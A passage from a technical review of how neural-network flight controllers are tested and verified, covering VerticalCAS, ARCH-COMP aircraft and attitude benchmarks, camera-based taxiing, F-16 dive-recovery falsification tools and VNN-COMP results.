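The strongest pull-up allowed is g/3, or 10.7 feet per second squared. Even with this pull-up, after two seconds an aircraft that started at 28.5 feet per second is only 93.5 feet above the intruder, and one that started at 25.5 is 99.5 feet above it. Both have failed, whatever the network advised. The tools run on this benchmark in 2026 found violations at both starting rates, but these are not evidence of a bad network.

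VerticalCAS has a complete table to compare against, so one can also require the networks to agree with it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) takes this approach to certification. It compares the network with the table at every grid point and stores the table's advisory wherever they differ. If the 94.9% agreement holds for level intruders, about 48,000 of some 935,000 states would need a stored correction. This ensures that the network and its corrections together match the table at every grid point, but not that the table itself keeps aircraft apart. The paper also warns that the published code uses slightly different parameter ranges from the original VerticalCAS.

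### The ARCH airplane and attitude cases

ARCH-COMP has two further flight cases, in which the network controls the motion directly instead of advising a pilot. The "airplane" has 12 variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate, about as many as an F-16 model without its engine and inner loop. Its velocity equations have the same form as the F-16's, but the forces in them come from the network instead of aerodynamic tables. The network sets three turning moments, Mx, My and Mz, and three forces, which Sasaki and colleagues say include the aerodynamic forces. The aircraft therefore cannot stall, and it could hover or fly sideways.

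The benchmark also sets the mass, gravity and all three moments of inertia to 1. With equal moments of inertia, the terms that couple the three rotations cancel, and the equations for the rotation rates p, q and r shrink to

dp/dt = Mx, dq/dt = My, dr/dt = Mz

The remaining difficulty is mostly in the geometry of turning and moving at the same time.

The network was trained to imitate another controller and acts ten times a second. Position and rotation rates start at zero, while the three velocities and three angles can each start anywhere between 0 and 1. For two seconds, the sideways position and all three angles (in radians) must stay between −1 and 1. This is demanding because, with all six quantities at 1, the aircraft starts at the edge of its permitted angles and moves sideways at 1.27 units per second. Without braking, it would leave the permitted region in about 0.8 seconds. Every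 tool run on this case in 2026 found a violation.

The attitude case is a rotating body with six variables and no position. Three of them are rotation rates:

dω₁/dt = ¼(u₀ + ω₂ω₃)

dω₂/dt = ½(u₁ − 3ω₁ω₃)

dω₃/dt = u₂ + 2ω₁ω₂

These are the standard equations for a rotating body with moments of inertia 4, 2 and 1. Because the moments differ, rotation about two axes affects rotation about the third, unlike in the airplane case. The network sets the three torques u ten times a second. It has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and learned from a known nonlinear controller.

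The other three variables are Rodrigues parameters, which describe an orientation by the axis of a single rotation, scaled by the tangent of half its angle. The equations printed for them appear to be wrong, because they have ψ₁² + ψ₂² + ψ₃² where the standard formula has products such as ψ₁ψ₂. In the benchmark, a body that has turned about its first axis and keeps spinning about it also starts to tilt about the other two, which no real body does. Researchers can still use the case to compare tools, since all the tools analyse the same equations, but it is not a model of an aircraft or a spacecraft.

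Each of the six variables starts in a range only 0.01 wide. The state must stay out of a box for three seconds, and it is inside the box only if all six variables are in their forbidden ranges at once. The box has no obvious physical meaning, unlike the ground or another aircraft.

### Taxiing by camera

In the taxiing case, a network steers an aircraft along a runway using images from a camera on its wing. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, describe a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second. The plant has only two variables, the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ:

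p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Here v is the speed, L the distance of 5 metres between the front and back wheels, and φ the steering angle. The network estimates p and θ from the image, and a fixed rule then steers:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

With angles in degrees, an aircraft parallel to the centre line but 5 metres from it steers 3.7° back towards it. The model leaves out wind, skidding and changes of speed.

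The camera makes this controller hard to verify, because proving anything about the controller requires knowing which images it could receive in each position, and nobody can write a formula for every image that looks like a runway. Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network, trained as a generative adversarial network. In this method, a generator learns to produce images while another network learns to distinguish them from the training images, until the two sets are hard to tell apart. Their generator takes p, θ and two extra numbers, which are meant to capture differences such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

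If the generator's output feeds straight into the controller, the two form one network with four inputs. A tool can then determine which steering angles are possible for a range of positions, without handling images as inputs. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centre line, which keeps it on the runway. It must also move towards the centre and remain near it.

Katz and colleagues simplified the problem in several ways. They cropped the images and reduced them to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Most verification tools could not handle the kind of network that generates the best images, so the researchers trained a simpler network to copy it. They also restricted the two extra inputs to between −0.8 and 0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the edges of the original range.

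A proof therefore covers only the images this generator can make. To measure how well these match the training images, Katz and colleagues took each training image and found the closest image the generator could produce. The check is sensible, but all 10,000 training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway in the X-Plane simulator. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for future work. Cai, Fan and Bak, who later used the same case in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), state that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

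In other respects the model is harsher than reality, which can make a safe controller look unsafe. The analysis allows the two extra inputs to take any value in their range at every control step, so the runway markings can jump about in ways they never would when seen from a moving aircraft.

VNN-COMP includes an open-loop version called LinearizeNN, with 60 problems. Each concerns a small region of inputs x and asks whether the network's output y stays close to a linear formula:

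Ax + b + lower margin ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + upper margin

If the network's output stays within the margins around the formula throughout a region, a closed-loop tool can replace the network there with the formula and the margins. The combined network has about 203,000 parameters. Based on the layer sizes that Katz and colleagues give, about 98% of these belong to the generator, which imitates the camera. Most of a tool's computation therefore goes to the generator and very little to the controller.

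### Realistic aircraft or large networks

The case with the largest network has the simplest plant, and the most realistic aircraft originally had no network. The exception is Sheikhi and Bak's benchmark, whose two F-16s combine realistic aerodynamics with 45 networks. Cai and colleagues note that the networks in the 2023 ARCH competition generally had only a few dozen neurons.

The variable counts in the table below exclude constant speeds and the previous advisory. When a benchmark has several networks, only one runs at a time.

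| Test case | Variables | Aerodynamics | Network parameters | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 dive recovery | 16 | Wind-tunnel data | None in the original | Stay above the ground |
| ACAS Xu with F-16s | 32 | Wind-tunnel data | 45 × 13,000 | Stay 500 ft apart |
| ACAS Xu with Dubins aircraft | 6 | None, turns are immediate | 45 × 13,000 | Stay 500 ft apart |
| VerticalCAS | 3 | None, pilot sets the acceleration | 9 × 1,900 (ARCH) or 2,900 (original) | Keep altitudes 100 ft apart for 10 s |
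| ARCH airplane | 12 | None, network sets the forces | Not stated | Stay inside a region for 2 s |
| ARCH attitude control | 6 | None, network sets the torques | 9,000 | Avoid a region for 3 s |
| Taxiing | 2 | None, steering geometry only | 203,000, mostly the generator | Stay on the runway and settle near its centre |

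## Searching the simulator for a crash

A falsification tool can search for a crash using only a program that simulates a flight, so the controller can be a script, a neural network or a mix of both. The F-16 case in ARCH-COMP uses the scripted dive recovery, but the search would work the same way with a neural network.

### Turning a requirement into a number

The tool needs the requirement in a form that a computer can evaluate. The usual choice is signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. It combines comparisons such as "altitude > 0" with "not", "and" and "or", and with the time operators "always", "eventually" and "until". The F-16 requirement is

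always[0, 15] (altitude > 0)

which means that the altitude is above zero at every moment from 0 to 15 seconds.

Fixed rules turn any such formula into a robustness value for a given flight. Yancosek and Baheri (2024), in *BEACON*, a paper on a search method of that name, use the standard ones:

| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| altitude > c | altitude − c |
| not A | minus the value of A |
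| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always[a, b] A | the lowest value of A between times a and b |
| eventually[a, b] A | the highest value of A between times a and b |

For the F-16, the robustness value is therefore the lowest altitude of the flight. In an invented example, two flights start at 3,000 feet. Flight A dives at 63°, and flight B dives at 72° with its wings banked more steeply.

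| Altitude (ft) | 0 s | 2 s | 4 s | 6 s | 8 s | Lowest in 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,080 | 610 | 650 | 570 |
| Flight B | 3,000 | 1,930 | 860 | 175 | −10 | −15 |

Flight A has a robustness value of 570 and passes. Flight B has a value of −15, so it has crashed and the search can stop. The robustness value is most useful before any flight has failed. If a third flight cleared the ground by 30 feet, its pass-or-fail result would be the same as flight A's, but its lower robustness value would be a reason to try starting conditions close to those of the third flight.

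Operators can also be nested. "Reach 500 feet within 10 seconds, then stay within 20 feet of it for 5 seconds" becomes

eventually[0, 10] always[0, 5] (|altitude − 500| < 20)

For each moment in the first ten seconds, the tool finds the worst deviation over the following five seconds, then takes the best of these results.

When a requirement combines quantities in different units, the robustness value can depend on only one of them. Suppose the aircraft must stay above the ground and below 9 g, and in one flight it clears the ground by 400 feet and peaks at 8.5 g. The robustness value is the smaller of 400 and 0.5. The aircraft could come within a foot of the ground without changing that value, so the search gets no information about altitude. Khandait and colleagues call this the scale problem. ForeSee, one of the tools in the competition, avoids it by choosing one part of the requirement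 at a time and searching on that part's value alone. The F-16 requirement has only one quantity, so it doesn't have this problem.

### Choosing the next flight

The tool then simulates a flight, computes its robustness value, and passes the result to an optimiser that chooses the next start. It repeats this until it finds a negative value or has used up its simulations. The tools differ mainly in what guides the choice of the next start.

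Simulated annealing uses only the current flight. It makes a random change to the start and simulates again. If the new robustness value is lower, it moves to the new start. If the value is higher by Δ, it still moves with probability

exp(−Δ/T)

where the "temperature" T falls during the search. With Δ at 50 feet, the chance of moving is 61% when T is 100 and under 1% when T is 10. The early freedom to get worse helps the search escape from a start that is merely the worst in its neighbourhood.

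CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, draws a batch of starts from a normal distribution, simulates them all, and fits the distribution's mean and spread to the few with the lowest robustness values before drawing the next batch. The batches drift towards lower robustness and stretch along whichever combination of variables matters.

Bayesian optimisation uses every flight so far. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted robustness value m and an uncertainty σ for any start not yet tried. Yancosek and Baheri's version picks the start that minimises

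m − √ξ · σ

where ξ sets how much the search favours the unknown. Suppose √ξ is 2. A start with a prediction of 100 feet and an uncertainty of 20 scores 60, while one with a prediction of 250 and an uncertainty of 150 scores −50. The search tries the second, although the model expects it to be safer. This makes good use of each simulation, but it assumes that the robustness value changes smoothly with the start. Yancosek and Baheri list this as a limitation. It matters for the F-16 because of the recovery's mode switches.

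Some tools build a faster approximation of the simulator, called a surrogate, and search that instead. ARIsTEO looks for a failure in the surrogate and then checks it in the real simulator. If the aircraft survives there, the tool uses the result to improve the surrogate and tries again. ARIsTEO is meant for models that take hours to simulate once, and the F-16 model is faster than that. FlexiFal's surrogate is a decision tree, which divides the possible starting conditions into boxes and predicts a robustness value for each box. The tool then looks for a crash in the box with the lowest prediction.

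Tree search and reinforcement learning can both build a test piece by piece. FalStar, a tree-search tool, begins with simple inputs at extreme values and tries finer ones later. CRLFal, introduced in 2026, trains a neural network to choose an input, observe part of the simulation and choose again. Its reward measures how much the latest behaviour contributed to breaking the requirement, so the network gets feedback before the simulation ends. Both approaches suit systems with an input that changes over time, such as a car's throttle. The F-16 case has no such input, because three starting angles determine the whole flight. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021) report in *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* that FalStar's usual strategy therefore did not apply to the F-16. It used Nelder–Mead instead, a simple method that moves a small cluster of starting points downhill.

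The other new tool in 2026, GLLMPro, uses a language model to generate tests. Each prompt contains the requirement, a description of the system's inputs, and the robustness values of earlier tests. The model generates up to eight candidates, and the tool discards any that are malformed, out of range or already tried. GLLMPro has no result for the F-16, but two results from a car's automatic transmission suggest when a language model helps. One requirement is that the car's speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds. GLLMPro found a violation with its first simulation in all ten runs, while random search failed in all ten with up to 1,500 simulations each. The prompts kept the original signal names, and "throttle" and "brake" make full throttle with no brake an obvious test. The benchmark is also old and public, so it may have been in the model's training data. Another requirement forbids the car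 from going too fast while its engine speed stays low, which makes the right input harder to guess. GLLMPro needed 351 simulations on average to violate that requirement, compared with 149 for random search. Its developers used an August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, so current models may well do better.

### The F-16 in ARCH-COMP 2026

The competition varies only the aircraft's attitude at the start of the dive: roll from 36° to 51°, pitch from −72° to −63°, and yaw from −67.5° to −22.5°. Each tool gets ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations.

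Four entries report a crash in all ten runs. Judging by the column order and earlier years' results, they are ATheNA, CRLFal, FlexiFal and Ψ-TaLiRo.

| Tool | What guides the search | Mean simulations to a crash | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | 45.9 | 33 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 123.0 | 125 |
| ATheNA | Annealing with a hand-written hint | 147.0 | 141 |
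| FlexiFal | Decision tree | 388.5 | 375.5 |

Only the CRLFal and ATheNA results appear to be new. Khandait and colleagues say that Ψ-TaLiRo's results are carried over from 2025, and FlexiFal's F-16 figures are the same in both years. ATheNA's mean was 172 in 2025 and 156 in 2024, which gives a rough idea of how much an average over ten runs can vary. The gap between Ψ-TaLiRo and ATheNA is therefore too small to mean much, but the gap between CRLFal and FlexiFal is large enough to be meaningful.

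### A search with two dimensions

The tools search over roll, pitch and yaw, but yaw cannot affect the result. The simulator has a flat Earth and no wind, and the recovery logic does not use the heading, so two dives that differ only in yaw have the same altitude at every moment.

With two variables, a grid search is practical. A grid of 38 by 38 starts takes 1,444 simulations, which is within the competition's budget, and puts neighbouring starts 0.4° apart in roll and a quarter of a degree apart in pitch. A user who didn't notice that yaw is irrelevant and spread the same budget over all three variables would get 11 values of each. Because yaw doesn't affect altitude, those runs would produce only 121 different altitude histories, each repeated 11 times.

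A grid would also map where the crashes are, unlike a search that stops at the first crash. The published results only hint at how much of the range leads to a crash. Ψ-TaLiRo's optimiser samples 100 starts before it begins to choose between them. Its median run needed 125 simulations, so in at least half the runs none of those 100 starts led to a crash. If crashes filled 2% of the range and the samples were random, only about one run in eight would get through 100 starts without a crash, so the true share is probably lower. Part-X, a tool that also estimates the size of the failing region, found no crash.

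The share of the range that crashes fill matters because random search is the natural baseline. If crashes fill 1% of the range, random search needs 100 simulations on average, fewer than three of the four tools need. If they fill 0.1%, it needs 1,000, and all four tools are clearly better than chance. Whether the tools beat random search on the F-16 is unsettled. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu et al., 2025) states that random search was not assessed on this benchmark, and the 2026 results do not include it either.

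### The missing altitude

The competition reports do not state the altitude at which the dive begins, although this largely determines how hard the search is. By the pull-up height formula, at 540 feet per second and 5 g, the steepest dive in the range loses roughly 280 feet more while levelling out than the shallowest. It also loses about 65 feet more during two seconds of delay and rolling. An extra 15° of bank adds perhaps another 80 feet, if the aircraft rolls at 100° per second. The worst start should therefore bottom out a little over 400 feet below the best one. If the dive began a few hundred feet higher, no start would lead to a crash, and if it began a few hundred feet lower, every start would.

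The benchmark's default dive falls within the competition's ranges, and its usual starting altitude of 3,600 feet should leave enough height for the recovery. The competition's aircraft therefore probably starts lower or begins its recovery later. The model is in the competition's public repository, so users can check the altitude before comparing their results with the published ones.

It also affects what we can infer about the controller from a crash. Pulling 6 g instead of 5 in the steepest dive would reduce the altitude lost by about 270 feet. If the failing flights go only slightly below zero altitude, as expected when crashes are rare, a small change to the recovery would prevent them. Such crashes result from the chosen altitude and the 5 g setting, and aren't evidence of a hidden flaw in the logic.

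By the same reasoning, the worst start should be the corner of the range with the steepest dive and the largest bank. The 2021 results do not fit this well. In that year, each tool had 50 runs of up to 300 simulations:

| Tool in 2021 | Runs that found a crash | Mean simulations when successful |
|---|---|---|
| S-TaLiRo | 7 of 50 | 127.6 |
| Breach | 1 of 50 | 297 |
| ARIsTEO | 0 of 50 | |
| zlscheck | 0 of 50 | |
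| FalStar | 1 of 1 (no randomness) | 69 |

Breach's strategy begins by testing the corners of the search range, and three variables give only eight. If it did so here, none of them led to a crash. FalStar also began from extreme values and still needed 69 simulations. One possible reason is that the aircraft switches from rolling to pulling only when its wings are level. The timing of the switch may depend irregularly on the initial bank, for example if the aircraft overshoots and has to roll back, in which case a start inside the range could be worse than one at a corner. This might also explain why zlscheck failed, since it follows the gradient of the robustness value, which a mode switch can make misleading.

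However, the tool FReaK reported a crash on its first simulation in every run in 2025. *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report* (Khandait, Formica and colleagues, 2024) gives the same result for the year before. If crashes are rare, FReaK is unlikely to have found one by luck on the first try ten times in a row. Either it began from a starting state that happens to lead to a crash, or it did not simulate quite the same problem as the other tools.

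### Whether the comparison is fair

ATheNA combines the robustness value with a second score that an engineer writes by hand. For the competition, its developers wrote these scores by reverse-engineering each model. For the F-16, the handwritten score directs the search to maximise the initial roll angle and minimise the initial pitch angle, and it counts for half of the total score. The competition asks participants not to build knowledge of the solution into how they set up the inputs, and this score seems to go against the spirit of that rule. But Khandait and colleagues disclose it in full, and an engineer testing a real controller would be foolish not to use such knowledge. It also seems to have helped little, as Ψ-TaLiRo needed slightly fewer simulations without it.

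FlexiFal's developers tuned the size of its initial data set and the number of random simulations by trial and error for each problem, aiming for the smallest numbers with which it still found a failure. This tuning gives FlexiFal a less visible advantage, and the published counts presumably leave out the simulations used for it. CRLFal was limited to 100 simulations per run and still found a crash every time.

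Counting simulations also ignores the time a tool spends computing between them. Ernst and colleagues defend the measure by noting that simulation usually takes most of the time. That is less true of the F-16 benchmark, which is quick to simulate. Part-X spent only 39% of its time there on simulation, the lowest share of any benchmark it ran. A tool that needs fewer simulations but computes for longer between them could easily take the longest overall.

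The most serious problem is that no one has independently confirmed the crashes. Since 2021, the organisers have used a separate checker to rerun the failing inputs that participants submit. In the first year, this uncovered configuration errors and numerical discrepancies. Even valid results can fail the check for reasons as minor as rounding. In a car-engine benchmark, throttle angles had to be below 61.2°, and some that were just below it became invalid when the results file rounded them up to 61.2°.

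The checker does not support the F-16, so every F-16 success rate in the competition is self-reported. Khandait and colleagues planned in 2024 to add support in the next edition, and the 2025 and 2026 reports repeat the plan. Mistakes are plausible, since the 2019 report printed the wrong ranges for pitch and yaw, though Ernst and colleagues say the tools used the correct ones. A reported crash consists of only three angles, so rerunning one would take a fraction of a second.

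### BEACON

BEACON combines Bayesian optimisation with ideas from CMA-ES. It searches one small zone at a time, running 20 simulations in each. The five simulations with the lowest robustness values determine the next zone, which extends one standard deviation either side of their mean starting value in each variable. If those five started at altitudes of 1,000, 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 and 1,400 feet, the next zone would cover about 1,040 to 1,360 feet. When two zones bring no improvement, the search moves to an unexplored part of the range.

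Yancosek and Baheri tested it on the F-16 with five budgets from 100 to 500 simulations, and repeated each test 150 times.

| Method | Simulations | Share that ended in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| BEACON | 100 to 500 | 84.2–89.9%, average 86.1% |
| Bayesian optimisation alone | 100 to 500 | 77.3–81.4%, average 79.3% |
| CMA-ES alone | 6,442 on average | 53.9% |

These figures are not comparable with ARCH-COMP's ten out of ten, because ARCH-COMP counts the runs that find at least one crash, while BEACON's rate appears to be the share of all simulated flights that crash. The paper's figure of 1.11 simulations per violation fits this reading, since it is 1 divided by 89.9%. A method can score well on BEACON's measure by finding one crash early and then repeating it with small variations. The repeats help to map a failing region, but an engineer looking for different kinds of failure would learn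 little from them.

BEACON's starts are also much more dangerous. Altitude ranges from 900 to 4,000 feet and speed from 340 to 740 feet per second. Pitch ranges from −90° to about −97°, so the aircraft begins in a vertical dive or past it. The pitch and yaw ranges match the ones misprinted in the 2019 competition report and probably came from there. The simulator's roll and yaw equations break down at −90°, so flights that start near it may not be reliable.

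From a vertical dive, the height formula for a 5 g pull-up reduces to

ΔH = (V²/g) · ln(5/4)

At 740 feet per second this is about 3,800 feet, so an aircraft at that speed survives only if it starts near the top of the altitude range. If every combination of altitude and speed is equally likely, about 40% of starts end in a crash even when the aircraft pulls up immediately. Allowing two seconds for the delay and the roll raises the share to roughly two-thirds.

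Yancosek and Baheri give no results for random search. By this estimate, between 40% and 70% of randomly chosen flights would crash. BEACON's 86% is above that range, but CMA-ES's 54% is about what randomly chosen starts would give. Finding a first crash in these ranges should take only two or three random simulations.

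## Proving that no start leads to failure

To prove that a controller never fails, a tool has to follow whole sets of states instead of single flights.

### How a closed-loop proof works

Most tools repeat the same steps every time the controller runs:

1. Enclose the initial set in a shape that a computer can store, such as a box with a lower and an upper limit for each variable.
2. Bound the network's output over that shape. The answer might be that the load-factor command lies between 2.1 and 2.6 for every state in the box.
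3. Push the shape through the aircraft's equations for one control period, allowing for every command within those bounds.
4. Check whether the result overlaps the unsafe states.
5. Use the shape at the end of the period as the start of the next one, and continue until the time limit.

The check has to include the states between control steps, because an aircraft could touch the ground and be back in the air by the next step. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes both the set of states at the end of each control period and a "tube" of all states visited during it.

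Every step rounds outwards, so the computed set includes every possible flight. Some of this overestimation is unavoidable because no program can compute exact reachable sets for every system that mixes continuous motion with mode switches, as Kresse and colleagues point out.

A proof usually covers only the time span that the tool analysed. But if the set of reachable states at one step lies inside the set from the step before, each later set will also lie inside the one before it, and the controller is safe forever. A dive recovery does not need such a proof, since its requirement covers only 15 seconds.

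A simple verification tool can greatly overestimate the range of states a system can reach. For example, suppose a plant has one variable, x ← x + 0.1u, and its controller computes u = −5x. Each step halves x, so starts between −1 and 1 lead to values between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step. The tool finds that u lies between −5 and 5, then combines every possible x with every possible u, so it computes a next x between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the true range has shrunk to about ±0.001, while the computed range has grown to about ±58.

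The simple calculation ignored how u depends on x. The largest upward commands occur only when x is at its lowest, but the box allows them at any x. This is a serious problem for an aircraft like the F-16, which stays stable only through constant corrections. If the analysis doesn't match each correction to the error it corrects, the calculation soon includes states in which the aircraft is out of control.

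### Linear bounds, zonotopes and Taylor models

The main methods differ in how they keep that link.

With linear bounds, a tool encloses the network's output between two linear functions of its input. In the example, it might establish that

−5x − 0.2 ≤ u ≤ −5x + 0.2

The next x then lies within 0.02 of 0.5x, so the set shrinks to ±0.52 instead of growing to ±1.5.

The tool finds such bounds by working through the network neuron by neuron. Most of these networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. If a neuron's input is always positive or always negative over the set, the tool needs no approximation. Otherwise, it bounds the output between two lines. For example, if the input z ranges from −1 to 3, the output lies below the line 0.75(z + 1) and above any line αz with α between 0 and 1. CROWN is the best-known version of this method,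 and α-CROWN refines it by adjusting the slopes α to make the final bounds as tight as possible.

A zonotope describes a set as a centre plus several fixed vectors, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. Variables that share a factor move together. Suppose that

altitude = 1,000 + 10a + 5b

climb rate = −20 − 2a

After ten seconds at a constant climb rate, the altitude is 800 − 10a + 5b, which lies between 785 and 815 feet. A box would treat the altitude and climb rate as unrelated and give a range of 765 to 835 feet. Zonotopes handle linear equations exactly, but each neuron that could be on or off adds another factor to account for the approximation error. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products such as ab and so can describe curved sets.

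A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that contains the error. For example, θ − θ³/6 approximates sin θ with an error of at most |θ|⁵/120. The error is at most 0.00026 for angles up to half a radian, but it can be 32 times larger for angles up to one radian. Taylor models suit the aircraft's equations better than the network, so CROWN-Reach combines them with linear bounds for the network, and JuliaReach combines them with zonotopes.

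*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes early methods for connecting the two halves, which translated the network into a form that Flow\*, a Taylor-model program, could analyse. These methods often produced very large over-approximation errors.

### Why the computed set grows, and what splitting costs

Even a good method adds some error at each step, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. A larger set makes more neurons uncertain and covers more of the curve in the aircraft's equations, so each step tends to add more error than the last.

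Rotation also adds error. If a square turns by 45° and the tool encloses it in an upright box, the box is about 1.4 times as wide as the square. If the tool then turns and encloses each new box in the same way, after eight turns the square is back where it started but the box is 16 times as wide. This is called the wrapping effect. *Closing the Loop*, which introduces the tool CLIPPER, says the effect is probably why CORA does better than CLIPPER on tasks in which a vehicle changes heading, since CLIPPER reports its sets as upright boxes. A rolling fighter would probably cause the same problem.

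One remedy is to analyse several control steps together. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes two options, which are to run a one-step calculation T times or to run a single calculation over T linked copies of the loop. The single calculation can keep the links between early and late states, but it takes more computing.

The other common remedy is to split the initial set and analyse each piece separately. The neuron with inputs from −1 to 3 needs no approximation in a piece where its inputs all fall on one side of zero, and halving the range of θ makes the error in approximating the sine 32 times smaller. But halving the range of every variable produces 4 pieces with two variables, 64 with six and 65,536 with sixteen.

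The quadrotor benchmark in ARCH-COMP shows how quickly the number of pieces can grow when the initial set is divided. Its six position and velocity variables can each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. Sasaki and colleagues report that CROWN-Reach divided each of the three position ranges into eight and one velocity range into two, which makes 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach was not precise enough to prove the full case, but in about 10 seconds it proved a version with starts between −0.004 and 0.004. Covering the full initial set with pieces of that size would take 100⁶, or a trillion, and at 10 seconds each, one computer would need about 300,000 years. Slightly larger pieces might also work, so this is an upper estimate, but it shows why tool developers put so much effort into tighter bounds.

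### Proofs about the network alone

Open-loop proofs avoid most of this growth because the set passes through the network only once. Reluplex, the first solver of its kind designed for deep neural networks, proved ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. Each of the 300 ReLU neurons in an ACAS Xu network can be on or off, which gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations, so a solver has to rule out large groups of them at once. Ladner and colleagues write that the original checks took from seconds to days and some never finished.

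These problems have since become easy. In VNN-COMP 2026, three of the thirteen tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) decided all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 problems in the results. A violation here means that the network gives the wrong advisory for some input, not that two aircraft would collide.

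The improvement comes largely from combining linear bounds with splitting, a method called branch and bound. If the bounds are too loose to settle a problem, the tool splits the input range or treats a neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately, then tries each part again. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses linear bounds without splitting, proved 54 of the 139 true properties, while α,β-CROWN, which uses the same kind of bounds with splitting, proved all 139.

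*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* also cites an earlier comparison of methods for air-to-air collision avoidance, which found that no tool was both scalable and complete, meaning certain to reach an answer given enough time. That trade-off now hardly matters for networks as small as those in ACAS Xu.

Existing tools can also handle the taxiing networks. Eight tools proved the 59 true properties and found the one violation. A ninth, SobolBox, gave the same answers, but it relies on sampling, so its "holds" results are not proofs.

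Vibecheck came second overall, with no answers scored as wrong. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who also wrote the Python F-16 simulator, built Vibecheck in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

Some tools were less reliable. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. On ACAS Xu alone, a tool called ACT gave three. An engineer relying on a proof should therefore get the same answer from at least two independently written tools. A longer-term goal of the competition is to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

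An open-loop tool can also prove a closed-loop property if someone supplies a suitable certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that falls at every step. If the function falls everywhere in a region that the system cannot leave, every flight in that region approaches the target. The tool has to check only one step, so errors cannot build up over a long flight.

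VNN-COMP 2026 included 80 such problems for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, and two tools decided all of them. But the benchmark uses a small neural network in place of the quadrotor's equations, so the proofs may not hold for the original equations. Certificates are also often hard to compute in practice, according to *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026).

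### The aircraft cases in ARCH-COMP 2026

Closed-loop tools still work on a much smaller scale. The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 has 138 million parameters, whereas Sasaki and colleagues report that no network in their competition has more than a thousand neurons. All four tools ran on the same hardware, with these results:

| Case | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
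| Airplane | Violated, 6.8 s | Violated, 6.1 s | Violated, 1.9 s | No result |
| Attitude control | Proved, 5.2 s | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 7.2 s | Unclear, 0.9 s |
| Quadrotor | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Unknown | No result |

The airplane case was quick because one failed flight is enough to disprove safety. JuliaReach started the flight with every variable at its upper limit, and the aircraft drifted too far sideways within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds. JuliaReach computed this flight with guaranteed error bounds, so rounding cannot explain the failure.

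Attitude control is an easy case to prove because each variable starts in a range only 0.01 wide, compared with 0.8 for the quadrotor. The quadrotor also has twice as many variables and flies for five seconds instead of three. The quadrotor result is therefore the most impressive of the three and the closest to a realistic flight problem.

CORA was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, but this doesn't make it the better tool in general. Each team tunes its own settings, and on a double pendulum CROWN-Reach proved in 67 seconds a property that CORA did not prove.

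The competition used the same twelve benchmarks in 2025, so the two years are comparable. Some proofs got faster, such as JuliaReach's on the double pendulum, which went from 40 minutes to 14. But the sets of proved, violated and unknown cases hardly changed.

### Sample-and-hold against continuous feedback

A digital controller reads the state, computes a command and holds it until the next reading. The ARCH-COMP benchmarks specify this behavior, called sample-and-hold. immrax instead models the network as updating its command continuously, which can change the verification result.

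Take the plant dx/dt = u with the controller u = −25x. With continuous feedback, x falls smoothly to zero. If the controller updates ten times a second and holds its command in between, each period changes x to

x − 0.1 × 25x = −1.5x

The system overshoots zero and swings further out each time. A proof for the continuous version would be correct but would not apply to the digital one. Conversely, the other three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its requirement with sample-and-hold, but immrax found that it fails with continuous feedback.

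The competition report's results table lists the attitude control requirement as violated for immrax, but its text says that immrax verified it. A later passage fits the table, since it names attitude control as a case where continuous feedback changes the outcome. The published code could show which result is correct.

Some researchers use a third version of the loop, in which Euler's method advances the aircraft's state in a single jump from one control step to the next. *Closing the Loop* compares six tools on this version. An adapted immrax proved the attitude case in 20 seconds, and CLIPPER proved it in 3.5. None of the tools could prove the quadrotor case, including CORA and CROWN-Reach, which both proved its sample-and-hold version in 2026. Two controllers for an oscillating cart meet their requirement with sample-and-hold but violate it in the Euler version. Anyone who claims to have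 verified a controller therefore needs to state which version of the loop the proof covers.

### VerticalCAS by hand

VerticalCAS already works in one-second steps and is simple enough to check with a calculator. The earlier calculation showed that no advisory can save an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. At 28.5 feet per second, even a start at 133 feet fails. At 25.5, only starts within about half a foot of 129 feet fail, but a single failing start violates the requirement.

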